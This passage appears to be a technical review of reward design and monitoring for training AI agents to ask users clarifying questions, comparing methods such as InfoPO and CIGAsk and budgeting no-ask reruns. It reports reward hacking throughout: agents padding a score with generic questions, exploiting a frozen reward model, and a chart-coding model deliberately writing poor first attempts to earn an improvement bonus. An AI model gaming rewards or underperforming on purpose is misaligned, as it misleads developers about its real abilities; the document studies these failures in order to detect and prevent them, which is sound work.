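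The ungated agent seems to be gaming the score. A generic question such as "Could you tell me more?" can draw a long reply full of words for the agent to repeat, which raises the score even if the reply doesn't matter for the task. Kong and colleagues checked this by comparing questions whose responses were similar in length. Specific questions scored 0.32 higher than generic ones with the gate and 0.06 lower without it.

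Removing the gate also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 0.455 to 0.400, just below that of the best rival training method. On one of UserGym's reasoning games, the ungated agent scored 0.042, less than the untrained model's 0.062.

However, the gate never exceeds 0.5, so removing it may also have doubled the maximum weight on the information score, which could account for some of the damage. Kong and colleagues found that performance was stable for values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 but got significantly worse at 2.0. With UserGym's gate, a $\beta$ of 2.0 gives the information score more than half the weight of the task reward even when the outcomes differ as much as possible.

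Training on the information score without any task reward helped little. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 0.267 to 0.312, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.326 to 0.319. Even the small gain for Qwen2.5-7B is uncertain, because it is based partly on an impossible result, in which 34.2% of programs passed every test but the average program passed only 28.5% of its tests.

### When the scoring model changes during training

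CIGAsk uses a frozen reference model to measure how much a reply raised the probability of the correct answer. Li and colleagues retrained their 7B model on PACIFIC with parts of the reward changed or removed.

| Training reward | Answer score | Answer score when the model asked |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, with frozen scoring model | 0.795 | 0.768 |
| Complete, but scored by the model in training | 0.607 | 0.359 |
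| No information-gain score | 0.744 | 0.700 |
| No bonus for when to ask | 0.736 | 0.733 |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 |

Letting the model score its own questions was worse than not scoring them. The model also asked about only 23% of ambiguous questions, down from 87%, and its selectivity gap fell from 61 points to 14. Li and colleagues attribute this to the score drifting as the model changes.

The model doesn't seem to have learned to inflate its own score, because its average training reward rose only from 0.47 in the first 100 steps to 0.53 in the last 100. When the frozen model did the scoring, the average rose from 0.62 to 0.78. More likely, the score became too unreliable to learn from. This comparison uses a single random seed. Scoring with the model in training isn't always harmful, since InfoPO improved its agents that way.

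Freezing the scoring model doesn't rule out gaming either, because an agent can still learn to exploit the model's unchanging mistakes. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), an agent trained on a frozen reward model raised its predicted reward far above what it could actually achieve, while its true performance collapsed. The effect was severe in only one seed.

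### Questions the agent never asks

CIGAsk's information-gain score exists only for questions the agent asks, so it can't reveal a missed chance to ask.

CIGAsk adds to the problem by standardising each question's score against the average for its rollout group. If a group contains only one question, that question is exactly average and gets no credit, however useful it was. If an agent has a 10% chance of asking one question in any given rollout, only 8% of five-rollout groups will contain the two or more questions needed for a comparison. This matters because Li and colleagues started from a fine-tuned model that never asked anything when they tested it.

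The separate bonus for when to ask makes up for this. Without the bonus, the model asked about 17.1% of ambiguous questions, compared with 87.3% with it.

| | Asks | Doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

GRPO compares rollouts of the same task, so only the difference within each row matters. The bonus favours asking by 0.6 on ambiguous questions and answering by 0.3 on clear ones. If the agent also earned +0.3 for answering clear questions directly, the difference on clear questions would double to 0.6.

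*S1-VL* (2026) reports that a model with tools for examining images learned never to use them, because an early reward gave a full tool-use score to attempts with no tool calls. The revised reward gives no score for zero calls, a full score for one, and a lower score with each further call. This solved the problem, but it also rewards one tool call on tasks that need none.

The size of CIGAsk's bonus seems to matter, but the results are erratic. The answer score was 0.736 with no bonus, 0.702 with a bonus of 0.1, 0.795 with 0.3, and 0.703 with 0.5. There is no obvious reason why a small bonus would be worse than none while a medium one would be much better. Each figure comes from one run, so chance may explain much of the variation, including some of the main model's lead.

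Removing the bonus also roughly doubled how often the model's clarification attempts failed. In most failures, the model either answered its own question, writing something like "Which year do you mean? 2019" without waiting for the user, or restated the query without asking anything. Either way, the simulated user had nothing useful to respond to. CIGAsk deducts 0.3 for malformed questions like these.

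CIGAsk's score doesn't credit an answer the agent writes itself, because masking the user's reply leaves the agent's own text in place. IGPO masks nothing, so if a developer applied it to questions, the agent would earn credit for a lucky guess in its own text.

### Can an agent gain by doing worse without help?

Suppose the reward for a question is the agent's success rate with the reply minus its success rate without the reply. In the Boston example, the agent succeeds 80% of the time without asking and 100% of the time with a truthful reply, so the reward is 0.2. If the agent learns to do worse when it can't ask, succeeding only 30% of the time, the reward rises to 0.7. Users who answer its questions notice no difference, but those who don't are much worse off. Adding the ordinary task reward doesn't remove the incentive to do worse without a reply, because the agent's success rate with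 a reply is the same in both cases.

Whether training would teach the agent this strategy depends on how the developer measures success without help. If the developer measures it once per task and subtracts the same number from every rollout in the group, the subtraction has no effect, because GRPO also subtracts the group average. The danger arises when the developer reruns each rollout from partway through without letting the agent ask, because the agent's earlier actions then affect the result.

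For example, suppose the agent can check the user's calendar before asking a question. Without a reply, it would succeed 90% of the time if it had checked the calendar and 50% of the time if it hadn't. With a reply, it always succeeds. Checking first reduces the reward for the question from 0.5 to 0.1, so training favours asking before checking. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to fail.

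Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, observed the same kind of failure in a different task. Their model writes code to reproduce a chart, then revises the code based on the result. They tried adding a bonus of 0.1 whenever the second attempt beat the first.

| Training reward | First attempts that run | First score | Second attempts that run | Second score | Charts improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
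| Second attempt only | 91.8% | 81.8 | 95.2% | 83.9 | 3.4% |
| With improvement bonus | 64.5% | 66.7 | 96.0% | 84.3 | 87.5% |
| With improvement bonus and half the first score | 96.5% | 85.0 | 97.5% | 85.5 | 2.2% |

The bonus made the model appear much better at correcting itself, but its final charts were almost unchanged. Tang and colleagues conclude that it was deliberately producing very poor first attempts. The help in this case came from running the code. There seems to be no reported case of an agent doing the same with clarifying questions to a user, so that risk is still hypothetical, but a bonus of only 0.1 was enough to cause the problem in a similar setting.

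Methods that reward tool use can create the same incentive. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that can crop and zoom in on images. The model has to answer just before its first tool call and again after its last one, and it is rewarded for the difference in correctness. This removes the benefit of writing the answer early, since an early answer raises both scores. A version that added the two scores rewarded early answers and averaged 67.5% accuracy, compared with 72.0% for the full method.

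TACO rewards the difference in correctness between the model's answers before and after a tool call, which also reinforces the reasoning before the call. A model that is wrong before the call and right afterwards earns 2 from this part of the reward, while one that is right both times earns 0. Feng and colleagues tested for the opposite problem, in which the model inflates its early answers. The difference has a weight of only 0.15, compared with 1 for the final answer, and the trained model responded faster than the models it was compared with, so it probably wasn't learning to make unnecessary tool calls.

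### Designs that remove the incentive

Under the general condition in *RECIPE* (2026), improvement over a baseline is safe to reward only if the baseline does not depend on the action being rewarded. Developers can meet this condition in several ways.

One option is to train only the model that provides the help. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a model learns to write reasoning for a separate frozen model, so the frozen model's success rate without help stays constant for each problem. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) trains a question generator and keeps the agent that uses the answers frozen. Freezing the agent prevents training from making it worse at working alone, but also from teaching it to use answers better.

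*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) has one model think about a problem and another solve it. It measures the thinker's contribution by having the solver also attempt the problem without seeing the thinker's text, so nothing the thinker writes can affect that attempt.

Tang and colleagues had every rollout in a group revise the same first attempt at the code, and reinforced only the revisions. The model improved 14.4% of charts, and the code from its first attempts still ran 91.7% of the time. A developer could do the same with questions by branching all the rollouts from one saved state and training only on what follows.

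Another option is to reward the unaided attempt as well. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) train a model to answer a question, argue against its own answer and then decide whether to change it. The model earns 1 for a correct first answer, 1 for a correct final answer and 0.4 for judging the objection correctly. The credit for the final answer doubles if both the first answer and the objection were wrong. Recovering from two wrong answers therefore earns 2.4, the same as being right throughout, so the model gains nothing by making mistakes deliberately. The trained models became better at handling objections without losing accuracy on their first answers.

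A frozen scoring model like CIGAsk's offers only partial protection, because the agent still writes some of the text that the model scores. Suppose the user wants the Monday flight, and the reference model gives it a probability of 0.8 after a neutral question with the reply masked. If the agent instead asks, "You want Tuesday, right?", that probability might fall to 0.3. In both cases the user says Monday and the probability rises to 0.99, so the neutral question scores 0.21 nats and the misleading one scores 1.19. This example is hypothetical, and Li and colleagues didn't report such behaviour.

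*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* has less protection against reward gaming, because the clarifier being trained also computes the probability of the user's goal. It could raise its reward by assigning the goal a lower probability when the exchange is missing. The paper plots the probabilities with and without the exchange separately, which is a good way to detect this.

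### What to reward and what only to measure

The best argument for rewarding these scores is that the agent often learns nothing from the task reward. Kong and colleagues counted how many rollout groups had identical task rewards at the start of training.

| Model | UserGym | ColBench | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 31% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42% | 35% | 81% |

On τ²-Bench, every attempt probably failed in most of these groups, because neither model succeeded on more than 23% of tasks in any category before training. InfoPO can still learn from such groups if some questions influenced the agent more than others. Its agents started improving earlier than those trained with the rival methods and reached higher task rewards.

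This argument gets weaker as training goes on and outcomes start to differ. It then makes sense to reduce the weight on the information score, as InfoPO does, but not to drop the task reward.

Some developers also give behaviour bonuses only when the final answer is correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends this after a training run in which an agent collected points for good behaviour without getting more answers right. By step 1,302, its reward was still rising while its accuracy fell, and the failure showed only in its accuracy on held-out problems.

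Requiring a correct answer doesn't limit a bonus to cases where using a tool helped. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for answers that were correct and used an image tool. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that can read images, then used the tool much more often, both on problems it would otherwise fail and on problems it could already solve. The researchers could see this because they compared the model's results with and without the tool and didn't use that comparison in the reward.

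Developers who train agents to ask questions should likewise keep at least one test out of the reward, and that test should measure something different from the rewarded ones. If the reward includes a masked-answer score, the same score on new tasks is a poor check, as the answer checker's results on test problems showed. No-ask reruns on a random sample of questions would be a better check. If the reward uses ambiguity labels, the selectivity gap based on those labels isn't an independent test. With a bonus of 0.5, CIGAsk's gap was 60 points, close to the main model's 61, but its answer score was 0.09 lower.

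The developer should also record success with and without help separately, because the difference between them can grow just because success without help has fallen. In the chart experiment, the improvement figure alone looked like a great success, but the falling scores on first attempts revealed the problem.

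## Which tests are cheap enough to run throughout training?

Training already records every rollout, so a developer can count questions at every step with almost no extra computing. Masked-answer scores take a moderate amount. No-ask reruns take too much to run on every question, but a developer can run them on a small random sample. Repeated attempts without questions, and estimates of a question's value before the agent asks it, are better run only on occasional checkpoints (saved copies of the model).

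| Test | Extra text generated | Extra scoring passes | Extra simulator calls | Labels needed | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts from the logs | None | None | None | None, or ambiguity labels for the selectivity gap | An average |
| Comparing rollouts that asked with those that didn't, within a group | None | None | None | Task reward | An average over many groups |
| Masked answer, scoring the agent's next action | None | Two per question | None | None | One question |
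| Masked answer, scoring the correct result | None | Two per question | None | Correct answer or user's goal | One question |
| No-ask rerun | The rest of the task | None | Few or none if all later questions are blocked | Task reward | An average, unless repeated many times |
| Repeated sampling for uncertainty | One answer or attempt per sample | None | None if questions are disabled | Task reward for failure rates, none for disagreement | One task |
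| Expected value before asking | Imagined replies and draft answers | None | None | None | One question, before its answer |

The comparison within rollout groups needs no extra rollouts, but it is usually biased after the first turn, so it is mainly useful for checking whether the agent should open with a question.

The last two tests take so much compute because the model has to write a lot of text. REVOIR, for example, generates up to 25 possible user replies before a single decision. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran it with Llama-3.1-8B, it used 3,500 to 6,100 tokens per conversation, compared with about 300 for a plain ReAct agent. Voting over repeated samples used 1,600 tokens with five samples and 6,900 with twenty.

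Some measures of uncertainty take much less compute. A developer can log the agent's stated confidence and token probabilities at every step. Matsnev rules out token probabilities because many commercial models don't reveal them, but a developer training a model has access to them.

### Why scoring costs less than generating

Scoring 300 tokens that have already been written is faster than writing 300 new ones. The arithmetic per token is similar, but the computer must fetch the model's weights from memory each time it runs the model, and it runs the model 300 times to write the tokens but only once to score them. Scoring also doesn't have to wait for a simulated user or a booking system to respond.

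Kong and colleagues give the number of extra passes that InfoPO needs for each rollout group:

$$F = 2\left\lceil \frac{N}{B} \right\rceil$$

Here $N$ is the number of turns to score and $B$ is the number the computer processes at once. The factor of 2 comes from scoring each turn with and without the reply. $B$ was 4 on UserGym and ColBench, and 2 on τ²-Bench, where conversations are longer and take more memory. If five rollouts contain three questions each, scoring all 15 takes 8 passes with a $B$ of 4 and 16 with a $B$ of 2. InfoPO also scores tool outputs, so its totals are higher.

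On four A800 graphics processors (GPUs), the extra scoring made training take about 1.63 times as long on average, and generally less than twice as long. A 20-hour run would take about 33 hours. That is a large increase for a score that a developer only wants to log, although Kong and colleagues call it marginal. The added time depends mainly on how many turns the method scores, how long the conversations are, and how small the batches have to be. Kong and colleagues recommend the largest batches that fit in memory. They also save time by often cutting off the text after the action they are scoring.

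GRPO already calculates the probability of each token the agent wrote after the real reply, so a developer could in principle save time by reusing those values and running only the masked pass. A developer who isn't using the score as a reward also doesn't need to score every question. If the added time is proportional to the number of questions scored, scoring a random 10% would add about 6% to the running time instead of 63%.

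Li and colleagues report only total training times for CIGAsk. Reinforcement learning took about 22 hours for the 7B model and 10 hours for the 3B model on eight H100 GPUs, after about an hour and a half of fine-tuning. Over 300 steps, that is about 4.4 minutes per step for the 7B model and 2 minutes for the 3B model. These times include generating the rollouts, waiting for GPT-4o's replies and updating the model. They don't report the time for a run without the information-gain score. Computing the score probably takes a small part of the total time, because the correct answers are short and the training method already keeps a frozen model to limit how far the agent drifts.

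### A budget for no-ask reruns

InfoPO uses batches of 64 tasks with five rollouts each, or 320 rollouts per training step. If the agent asks three questions in each rollout, rerunning every question once could add 960 continuations, three times the number of rollouts already in the step.

Rerunning a random 5% of the questions takes only 48 continuations, which add at most 15% to the number of rollouts. The added compute is probably less than 15% because a continuation starts partway through the task. If the questions are spread evenly through the task, the average continuation covers about half of a rollout, and the added compute is closer to 8%. But an agent that can't ask may struggle and take more turns, so the developer should keep the usual limit on turns.

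After four steps, the developer has 192 pairs of outcomes. That is more than the 160 needed for a standard error of about 0.05 when the agent succeeds 80% of the time with the question and 60% without it. This calculation makes several assumptions:

- The developer chooses questions at random, whether or not the original rollout succeeded.
- The agent changes little over the four steps. If its asking rate jumps during that time, the average mixes different ways of behaving.
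- The pairs are independent. In practice, some will come from the same task, so the real error will be somewhat larger.

Four steps are enough to show that asking helps, but detecting a change in that benefit takes more. The difference between two successive four-step averages has a standard error of about 0.065, so an apparent fall from 0.2 to 0.1 could easily be due to chance. With 16 steps in each average, the standard error is about 0.03, and the same fall would be clear. But the agent may change more over 16 steps, so the result describes its recent average behaviour rather than how it behaves now.

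The developer also has to subtract the penalty for every question the rerun blocks. If a rerun blocks a randomly chosen question and all later ones, it blocks two on average in a rollout with three questions. At a penalty of 0.05 per question, a measured benefit of 0.2 leaves a net benefit of 0.1.

### What to measure and when

The schedule below is a proposal based on these costs. No published training run seems to have used all of it for questions to users, but several have used parts of it, mostly with tool-using agents.

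At every step, the developer should log the asking rate, the number of questions per rollout, repeated or malformed questions, replies such as "I don't know", and the share of rollouts that reach the turn limit. If the agent earns a reward for its questions, the developer should plot it separately from the task reward. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), which trains agents with imperfect simulated users, found through a simple count that about 70% of the conversations produced by ordinary GRPO contained an exactly repeated tool call. It also tracks the share of training conversations that use all 16 available turns.

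A change in a single count, such as turns or questions, is hard to interpret. As InfoPO's agents improved, they took more turns and then fewer on UserGym and ColBench, but fewer from the start on τ²-Bench. A rising number of questions therefore doesn't by itself mean that training is going wrong.

The success rate among rollouts that asked can also mislead, because an agent may ask mainly about hard tasks, which lowers the rate even if every question helps. CIGAsk's 7B model scored slightly lower on PACIFIC when it asked than it did overall, but that doesn't mean its questions did harm. *PRIOR* (2026) reports a similar figure for agents that use image tools, their accuracy on the problems where they used a tool, but it also tests the agents with their tools removed.

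The developer should rerun the random 5% of questions at every step and calculate masked-answer scores for the same questions, to check whether the scores still track usefulness. After 16 steps there are 768 questions, which the developer can split into a high-scoring half and a low-scoring half. If asking doesn't help more in the high-scoring half than in the low-scoring half, the score is no longer a useful guide. The next update doesn't depend on these tests, so they can run on spare machines using a saved copy of the model from the same step.

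*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* describes the closest published precedent for these reruns, although its agent searches, reads and checks documents instead of questioning users. The method returns to a random subset of decisions and runs the task to the end with both the agent's choice and an alternative. It uses the difference in score to correct a prediction of the decision's value that takes little compute. On two sets of questions that require several documents, the share of correct and fully supported answers was 4.2 and 3.9 percentage points higher than with a rival method that had the same access to reruns but didn't make this correction. Both methods could generate the same amount of text, including the reruns, so the gain didn't come from extra computing.

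That method uses the reruns for training, which is harder than monitoring. Its estimate for a decision that it reruns is

$$\hat{\Delta} = d + \frac{D-d}{q}$$

where $d$ is the predicted value, $D$ is the difference between the two outcomes, and $q$ is the probability of choosing that decision for a rerun. Suppose the prediction is 0.1, the rerun shows a difference of 1, and $q$ is 5%. The estimate is then 18.1, even though no decision can be worth more than 1. These estimates are correct on average, but individual ones can be wildly wrong. A 5% sample is therefore much better suited to measuring an average than to rewarding individual questions.

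For monitoring, choosing which decisions to rerun uniformly is also simpler and more suitable than the method's own approach. The method favors decisions that are likely to affect training most, which reduced the error in the training update by 7%. But uniform selection gave slightly more accurate estimates of the decisions' value, and the developer can average the results without weighting them.

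At checkpoints, the developer can run a more thorough test on a fixed set of tasks. For example, the agent could attempt each of 200 tasks, half of them underspecified, four times with questions allowed and four times with questions disabled. That makes 1,600 rollouts, the same number as in five training steps, so running the test every 50 steps adds about 10% to the total number of rollouts. The test measures the selectivity gap and the success rates with and without questions, and gives a rough estimate of each task's unaided failure rate.

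*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* tests 21 checkpoints, 80 steps apart, with and without image tools. It divides the difference in accuracy into gains, where the model fails without the tools but succeeds with them, and harms, where the reverse happens. Most of the improvement during training came from the models getting better without the tools. Training also reduced the harms, but did little to help the models use the tools to correct their failures.

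It would be useful to count the tasks an agent solves only when it can ask questions separately from those it solves only when it can't. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks without questions and 75 with them, asking might have gained 15 tasks and lost none, or gained 25 and lost 10. In the second case, the agent needs to learn to handle replies better. Some apparent gains and losses will be due to chance, so the developer should estimate them from several attempts per task.

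### Results that need a closer look

Different tests can move in different directions, and some combinations suggest a specific problem.

| What changes | Possible explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Replies change actions more, but reruns show no extra benefit | Replies affect wording or trivial choices, or the agent could manage without them | Read the highest-scoring questions and their reruns |
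| The reward for questions rises while the task reward falls | The agent is exploiting the question reward | Return to an earlier checkpoint and reduce or remove that reward |
| The agent asks more on fully specified tasks, with no rise in success | It is asking out of habit | Measure the selectivity gap for each type of task |
| Reruns show more benefit, but success without questions falls | The agent is getting worse at working alone | Compare unaided success on the fixed tasks |
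| The agent asks less, but its unaided failure rate stays the same | It is missing useful questions | Check whether bad simulator replies have discouraged asking |

*AdaVDR* (2026) trains an agent to research questions about videos and addresses the problem in the first row. It notes that a reward for useful evidence can credit a tool call even when the model could have obtained the same information without it. It therefore also weights the reward by how necessary the call was. Late in training, the reward was higher with this weight than without it, though it fluctuated a lot in every run.

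*Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) gives a real example of the second row. One version of its method rewarded an agent for choosing image tools that matched its stated goal, without checking what the tools returned. Late in training, the reward for tool calls rose while the reward for correct answers collapsed. The agent's image searches rose towards four per rollout, compared with about 0.5 in the versions that also considered the returned information. A developer who plotted only the combined reward could have missed these changes.

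In the paper, a language model also labelled each tool call in 300 rollouts from each trained model as redundant, irrelevant to the goal, made with the wrong tool, unused, or necessary. A developer could use a model to label questions the same way when the measurements that take less compute disagree, and read some of the questions to check its labels.

### When the tests are impractical

Some environments can't return to an earlier state. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* requires an exact copy of the tool state, including details the agent can't see, such as internal counters and which search index is in use. Simulated users are also less predictable than the memory lookups that Cai and colleagues rerun, which always return the same result. Kong and colleagues used a setting that lets the simulated user's wording vary, so repeating a question can produce a different reply.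 This makes the comparison noisier but doesn't bias the average if the user's goal stays the same. If the developer can't restore the environment, they can disable questions from the start in a random sample of rollouts, which only requires restarting the task.

Scoring and rerunning both take a lot of compute when conversations are long. InfoPO allows up to 50 turns on τ²-Bench, so a rerun from the fifth turn could take almost as much compute as a complete rollout. The developer could rerun fewer questions per step and average over more steps. Choosing only questions near the end would also save compute, but it would leave the early questions untested, and those may matter most.

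Human users are too slow to answer questions throughout training. At 30 seconds per answer, a training step with 960 questions would take eight hours of people's time. A checkpoint test with 100 tasks and three questions per task would take two and a half hours, which is feasible a few times per run. Once people have answered, the developer can calculate masked-answer scores from the recorded conversations without involving them again. A no-ask rerun doesn't need the person either, as long as it blocks every later question and the developer knows what the person wanted and can grade the result.
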